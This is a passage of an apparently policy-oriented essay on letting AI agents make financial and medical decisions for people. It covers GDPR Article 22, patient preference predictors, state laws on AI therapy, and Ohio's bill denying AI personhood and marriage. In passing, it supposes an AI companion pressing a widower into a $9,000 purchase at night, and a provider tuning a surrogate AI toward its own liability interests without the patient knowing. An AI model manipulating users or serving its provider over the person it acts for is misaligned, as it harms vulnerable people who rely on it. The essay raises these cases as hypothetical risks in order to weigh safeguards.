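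People can give up part of their right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone. An organisation may let a machine decide if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. When it relies on consent or a contract, it must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A loan applicant can therefore agree to an initial decision without human involvement, but she cannot be made to give up human review afterwards. She can also withdraw her consent, although that does not undo what the organisation lawfully did before.

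Britain loosened its rules in 2025 to allow more fully automated decisions, but people still have the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22 was meant for organisations that make decisions about people, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent that makes decisions for them. If an agent cancels its user's home insurance, the decision has legal effects on him, and the company running the agent processes his data to make it. A court could therefore require the company to provide a human to review the cancellation, or it could treat the decision as the user's own, made with a tool. Even if the article applied, the company's reviewer could not make the insurer restore the policy.

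Its structure is still a useful model for delegation. It lets people choose to have a machine decide first, which saves them time, and preserves a remedy for when the machine makes a serious mistake. A similar rule for financial agents would let the nurse skip approving each purchase but give her a right, which no terms of service could remove, to have a person at the company review the $2,600 laptop purchase.

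### The case for letting people delegate

The strongest reason to be wary of limits is how badly many people manage without help. According to Mills, only 9% of UK adults get traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If AI agents moved all of it to accounts paying three percentage points more, savers would gain £9 billion a year. This is a rough illustration, because banks would change their rates if so much money moved, but even a fraction of the gain would be worth having. Mills adds that people short of time, confidence or financial skill are among those who could benefit most.

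Delegation to an AI complicates Conly's argument that people's predictable mistakes justify restrictions. An agent that switches someone's savings account every year corrects one of these mistakes with that person's consent. If a legislature tried to protect people from bad software by making delegation difficult, it would leave them to keep making such mistakes themselves.

There is some evidence that automated help works best for those who need it most. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied customers of an Indian brokerage who adopted an automated portfolio tool. Customers who had previously held too few different shares spread their money more widely, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The tool was much simpler than today's agents,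 and customers chose whether to use it. Still, a rule that reserved delegation for experienced investors would have excluded those who gained.

Delegation also carries risks that a single user may not see. A man who chooses a bad pension harms himself and perhaps his family, but a fault in a popular agent could lead a million people to choose the same bad pension in a week. Mills warns that agents could become gatekeepers with their own commercial interests, and that users could gradually lose the ability to judge what the agents recommend. In his survey, 7% of adults had little confidence in using AI but tended to accept what it told them. A bad agent would hurt these people most. A test of financial knowledge might exclude them, but it might also exclude many people who would do well with an agent.

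These are reasons to regulate agents and their providers, but they hardly justify forbidding adults to use agents, since the law lets the same adults hold all their savings in cash or follow a stranger's investment tip. The case for a compulsory check is stronger when a payment is both large and hard to reverse, such as a house deposit or the transfer of a whole pension. Feinberg's standard also supports a check here, because a general instruction given in March is weak evidence that someone wants to move their life savings in October. Confirming again would take a user about a minute, a few times in a lifetime. The check would do the most good if the bank asked for the confirmation, so that an agent, or a companion that had won the user's trust, could not guide the user through it.

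Limits people set for their agents can protect them better than limits the state sets. The widower could have told an agent to hold any payment over $500 until his daughter had seen it, and to make him wait a day before changing that instruction. When his companion offered the $9,000 plan at two in the morning, the agent would have held the payment, and the offer would have expired at dawn.

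## Should a person be able to appoint an AI to make medical decisions?

A person who dislikes what a financial agent is doing can withdraw its permission the same day, but a health-care agent usually gains authority over treatment only once the patient has lost the capacity to withdraw that authority.

Suppose a retired translator of 74 has no children and has outlived her husband and sister. For three years she has talked to an AI system about her arthritis, her faith and her husband's last weeks in intensive care. If she has a stroke, she wants the AI to decide on her treatment, because otherwise the choice may fall to a hospital committee that has never met her.

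American law mostly lets a person take medical advice from an AI and use one to write down their wishes, but it almost certainly does not let them appoint an AI to make medical decisions for them.

### Advice while the patient can still decide

A patient with capacity may refuse chemotherapy because of something she heard from a priest, a neighbour or a chatbot, and her doctor has no say over her sources. AI therapy is an exception, because three states passed laws on it in 2025.

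| State | What the law forbids | What an adult can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with a therapist's clients | Self-help material and chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy |
| Nevada | Presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care, and using AI to treat patients directly | Therapists who use AI for paperwork, and general chatbots |
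| Utah | Selling users' health information, and hiding advertisements or the fact that the chatbot is an AI | A chatbot sold for mental health support |

None of these laws punishes patients. In Utah, the translator could choose a chatbot for her grief once its provider told her it was a machine, but Illinois bars companies from selling her one, however well she understands it. Illinois's best defence is Huntington's point that the state already licenses human therapists. Patients struggle to judge a therapist's competence, and the state can revoke a licence.

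That defence would be stronger if Illinois offered AI systems a way to qualify. In a randomised trial that Dartmouth College researchers published in 2025, adults who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, but most chatbots that people confide in have had no such trial. Illinois still lets residents confide in those chatbots, as long as nobody presents them as therapy.

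### How often relatives guess right

Once a patient loses capacity, a surrogate decides for her, either an agent she appointed or, if she appointed nobody, usually a close relative. American courts generally expect surrogates to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains that substituted judgment matters most when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a better one.

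Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time on a question of whether to accept a treatment. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

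Written instructions remove some of the guesswork, but too few people write them despite decades of campaigning, and a form signed at 60 may not cover an illness that develops at 74. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made care more likely to match patients' goals.

### Predicting a patient's choice

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations and record details such as age and sex. When a patient lost capacity, the predictor would look up what people like her tended to choose. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would not respect her as an individual, because it would not draw on her own reasons.

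Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would further train a large language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, medical records and interviews, with her permission where possible. Doctors could then question the model, as a kind of simulated patient, about a situation she had never discussed.

Nobody has completed and formally tested a P4. The closest is a prototype by a group that includes Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the proposal. It predicted people's choices with up to 70.6% accuracy, about the same as a relative would.

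Earp and colleagues hope for much more. They cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, built a simulation of each person and had it answer a general survey of social attitudes. The simulations scored 85%, and Earp and colleagues write that similar accuracy on medical choices would far exceed that of most surrogates.

But the simulations matched people's actual answers only about 69% of the time. The same people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, and the 85% score is the first figure divided by the second. The surrogates' 68% has no such adjustment, so it is not comparable with the 85%. The study does show that some of the error comes from people's own inconsistency, which limits how reliably any predictor can match a patient's answers.

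A good P4 would still be useful. It could draw on more of a patient's past than any relative remembers and point to evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. His family could then judge how seriously he had meant it.

Earp and colleagues also acknowledge that language models can change their answers when someone rewords the question, and might fall back on the most common view in their training data. They add that people present a polished version of themselves online, and that researchers can test a P4 only on people who can still say what they want. They therefore want families to be free to ignore the P4, and humans to remain responsible for every decision.

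They argue that the P4 should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, not simply what the patient would have said, because a man with a morbid fear of needles might have refused a drip that his deeper values favoured. This means somebody has to decide which of a patient's fears count. The translator dreads ventilators because of what she saw happen to her husband. A designer could classify that dread as a considered judgement or a phobia, and the choice would determine her treatment.

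Families may also find a prediction hard to set aside. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman on a ventilator whose kidneys are failing. Her children doubt that dialysis will help her, but an algorithm predicts she would want it, perhaps because of cheerful Facebook posts from three years earlier. Since courts put a patient's own wishes ahead of other people's view of her interests, the doctors might feel bound by the prediction.

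Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues add that patients mispredict how they would feel about living with a disability. Many people who say they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury find, once they have one, that life is better than they expected. An AI that accurately predicted their stated preference would therefore repeat their mistake.

Earp and colleagues reply that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons, and that a conflicting prediction might expose a surrogate who is motivated by money. They suggest starting with small, controlled studies that check whether families feel pressure to defer. That seems right, because making the tool optional won't do much to relieve that pressure on a patient's exhausted children if everyone in the room has seen its prediction.

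### Teaching an AI one's values

The translator could avoid some of these problems by working with an AI while she can still correct it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study of advance care planning, tested a similar approach in four workshops, where 15 participants trained a prototype called ACPAgent to act as their personal proxy. Agreement with the prototype reached 86.7%, which surprised the researchers. They see a possible role for AI as a personal advocate that comes to understand its user over time.

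The figure is weak evidence of accuracy in a hospital. It matches 13 out of 15 people, so one person more or fewer would change it by almost seven points. The participants were also well enough to attend a workshop. People who agree with an AI's account of their wishes may have recognised their own views in it, or they may have been undecided and accepted a fluent suggestion. The researchers also warn about users' expectations, and about who would oversee such an agent and decide when to cut it off.

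It would be safer for the AI to draft the translator's instructions and for her to edit and sign them. Earp and colleagues credit this idea to two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style. If the AI wrote that she would refuse a feeding tube, she could add that she would accept one for three months if she had a fair chance of reading again. The document would then be hers, and doctors could use it without needing to know how she had produced the first draft.

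### Who answers for the decision

Some people will want to go further and let the AI decide for them. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, uses the term "roboagents" for chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions when they lose capacity. A roboagent could be a personal AI companion, which may have learned a lot about the patient, or a chatbot that nobody has trained on the patient's values. The essay explores the effects on autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' wellbeing, and calls for clear law on roboagents' legal status.

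Song would rule out AI surrogates on principle. Song would let medical chatbots give information and draw out a patient's preferences under strict governance. But Song argues that they should not take on moral reasoning or surrogate authority, even if they become reliable, because a surrogate must be able to answer for the decision, have legal standing and bear responsibility.

Human agents are rarely held liable for their mistakes. New York protects an agent from liability for any decision made in good faith, so a daughter who guesses wrongly about her father's wishes owes nobody damages. She is accountable mostly in other ways. The doctor can call her at midnight with new test results, a nurse can tell her that her father squeezed a hand when someone mentioned going home, and a court can question her and remove her if she is acting in bad faith.

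An AI could answer a doctor's call and give reasons for its decision, perhaps better ones than a frightened daughter could. But a judge could not test its good faith, and removing it would not penalize the company that ran it. Holding the company responsible instead would bring the company's own interests into the decision. A company that feared a lawsuit over a death might tune its AI to continue treatment whenever there was doubt, and a patient who had appointed the AI to avoid such treatment would never find out.

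Doctors would also be the ones switching off a ventilator on a program's instructions and, like Shiffrin's judge, they could refuse to take part.

### What the statutes require

Most American statutes predate the idea of AI health-care agents, but their wording excludes them. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law that several states have adopted, defines an agent as an "individual". New York defines an agent as "an adult", meaning a person aged 18 or over, or a younger person who is married or a parent. Counsel Stack's *Appointment of health care agent; health care proxy* reproduces the New York statute, whose standard form has spaces for the agent's home address and telephone number.

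The law also limits which people a patient may appoint. Nolo's *State Restrictions on Health Care Agents* (2025) lists each state's limits. Ohio generally bars a patient's attending physician, the administrator of her nursing home and anyone who works where she is receiving treatment from serving as her agent. Many states have similar rules, usually with an exception for relatives. A woman of sound mind in an Ohio nursing home can't appoint a care assistant who works there, even if the assistant has become her closest friend and she has thought about the choice for a year.

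Nolo explains that some states presume such people may have mixed motives. A doctor might want to try every procedure, and an institution might want to save time or money. The rule protects patients from a conflict of interest that would be hard to prove afterwards, when the patient can't testify. The same concern would apply to an AI system supplied by the hospital or an insurer, and to an AI companion whose provider earns a monthly fee for as long as the patient lives.

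New York also bars anyone who is already the agent for ten people from accepting an appointment from someone outside their family. This limit fits AI well because one system could be the agent for a million people and, as with pensions, one fault could affect them all.

South Dakota has no restrictions on who may serve as a health care agent, according to Nolo. Even there, a court would probably not accept a chatbot, because agency law treats it as a tool. Idaho abolished its restrictions in 2024, so a patient there may now appoint her own doctor, but probably not a chatbot, because a 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

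### Ohio's bill on AI spouses

A patient who has appointed nobody usually gets a surrogate from a list of relatives in state law, with the spouse at or near the top. Marriage is therefore another way to acquire medical authority, and Ohio's House Bill 469 would block this route more explicitly than any other. Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025.

*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the Ohio legislature's research office, describes a bill that would declare all AI systems nonsentient. Under the bill, no AI system could be a legal person, a spouse or domestic partner, a company director or manager, or an owner of property. Any attempt to make one a spouse or a company officer would be void, even if the couple wanted the marriage.

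Claggett's reason for the marriage clause is practical. Fox News reported that he does not want AI systems to gain the powers that spouses often hold, such as a power of attorney or the right to make financial and medical decisions. According to the Ohio House of Representatives, he has also said that the bill is more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions than about weddings.

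But the bill has no separate clause on powers of attorney. An Ohioan who could not marry an AI might still try to appoint one as a health-care agent, and to stop this the state would have to rely on the ban on personhood or its existing rule that agents must be at least 18. A sentence saying that only a human being may serve as a health-care agent would address the danger Claggett describes, without requiring legislators to decide whether any machine can or ever could feel.

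Most of the bill is about liability. By default, the user or owner would be responsible for any harm an AI system causes, and calling the system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce its owner's or developer's liability. A developer would be liable if a defect in the system's design or instructions caused the harm, but not merely because someone had misused it. This could work badly for patients, because if the translator followed her AI's advice and came to harm, she would be the user, so she would have to prove a defect to recover anything from the company.

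The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it would stop companies from blaming their AI agents for harm. TechNet, whose members include several leading AI firms, opposes it. TechNet told legislators that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any rule-based software, that the liability rules were "an existential risk" for developers, and that product liability law already covered defective design.

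Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, took a position between them. He agreed that the definition was too broad, since it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation, but said that product liability law generally does not cover software. He wanted to exempt open-source developers and to replace the vague duty to prioritise safety with a duty for companies to disclose how they had assessed risks. He also preferred the word "conscious" to "sentient", because animals are sentient and people do not ask them to make important decisions. Claggett said that amendments were coming.

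The bill has had three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), and has not advanced since. Claggett himself chairs the committee, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, reported that eight AI bills were pending there and that major rules were unlikely to pass before the end of 2026. If the bill does not pass before the two-year session ends, it will lapse, and someone would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

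Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted simpler laws that deny legal personhood to AI, mostly in lists that also cover things like animals and rivers. These laws don't need a clause about marriage, because something that is not a person can't be a spouse. Fox News describes a Missouri bill that is much closer to Ohio's. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, holding corporate roles or owning property.

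### A marriage only one partner can lose

These laws are based on an unexplained assumption that marrying an AI is a mistake. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) first takes the opposite view seriously. Cheong treats marriage as a bundle of legal rights, including medical decision-making, inheritance without a will and the right not to testify against a spouse. She assumes a companion far safer, more reliable and more emotionally capable than any now on sale.

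Her fictional example is Brad, a wealthy novelist in his sixties who cut off his abusive parents and long ago stopped speaking to his brother Greg, who only ever asked him for money. Brad has lived with a superintelligent companion since his forties. Under a typical state list, if he lost capacity without having appointed anyone, Greg might well decide whether Brad lived.

Cheong still concludes that the state should not let them marry. Marriage creates obligations on both sides, joins families, and leaves each partner vulnerable to the other. A company supplies Brad's companion and can alter or end it. Cheong argues that a relationship that depends on company policy and continued payment is a subscription. She proposes specific legal rights to meet the needs that such relationships create.

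Her argument is convincing about marriage, because a spouse takes on burdens as well as powers and the companion can take on no burdens. It is less convincing about medical authority alone, because patients may appoint an agent who has no other duties to them, and some pay a professional to do it. Brad's real problem is his brother Greg, and the law can solve it without a marriage. Brad can name a friend as his agent or, in states that follow the uniform act, sign a statement that disqualifies Greg.

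### A patient with nobody to appoint

The translator has no friend to appoint, so hers is the best case for a roboagent. In *Robot Surrogates* (2026), a post on the Medical Futility Blog, the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope explains that decisions for patients like her may go to a committee, a single physician or a public guardian, depending on the state and the hospital. All of them are strangers, so they are even less likely than a relative to choose as she would have. Pope therefore thinks AI predictions would help these patients more than anyone else, and asks whether the predictions should guide the decision-maker, set a default or determine the decision.

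She could argue that she is competent, that she understands the AI can be wrong, and that the decision concerns only her own body. She could add that a committee may also be wrong, and that it belongs to an institution that has to pay for her bed. Mill's objection to slavery does not defeat her argument, because the stroke, rather than the appointment, would end her later choices, and she would lose them just as completely under a human agent.

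The translator wants a roboagent because she is isolated, but her isolation also removes the most likely check on it. If the AI misread her, she would have nobody to notice, whereas a patient with a daughter would have someone at the bedside to say that the decision was not like her mother at all. Earp and colleagues can hardly imagine a better way than something like a P4 to estimate the wishes of patients without surrogates, but they say that such patients' vulnerability calls for special safeguards.

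The law can give her most of what she wants without giving the AI authority to decide. She can use the AI now to draft detailed instructions, then correct them and sign them before witnesses. Where those instructions clearly cover what has happened, the hospital should follow them even if the committee disagrees with her choice. The AI's predictions would count only in situations she had not foreseen. A state could require the committee to consult the predictions if she had asked it to, explain in writing any departure from them, and include someone from outside the hospital.

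Suppose she has the stroke, can't speak, and needs an operation that her instructions don't mention. The AI predicts that she would refuse. When the committee asks why, the AI shows it three conversations in which she said calmly that she would accept any risk to keep her languages but would not want to survive without them. The surgeon expects the operation to save her life but not her speech or understanding. The committee would need a very good reason to go ahead with the operation. If the AI had instead shown it a few despairing remarks from a winter when her arthritis was bad, the committee could reasonably give them little weight, while a roboagent with full authority might have given them more.

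The committee could still overrule the AI, even though she chose the AI to avoid the committee. If trials showed that predictors did much better than strangers for patients like her, the law should make them harder to overrule. Until then, she might do best to hire a professional. Some states license fiduciaries, who manage other people's affairs, and she could appoint one as her agent with instructions to consult the AI. She would have to pay the fiduciary and meet them a few times first, but the hospital would have someone to call.
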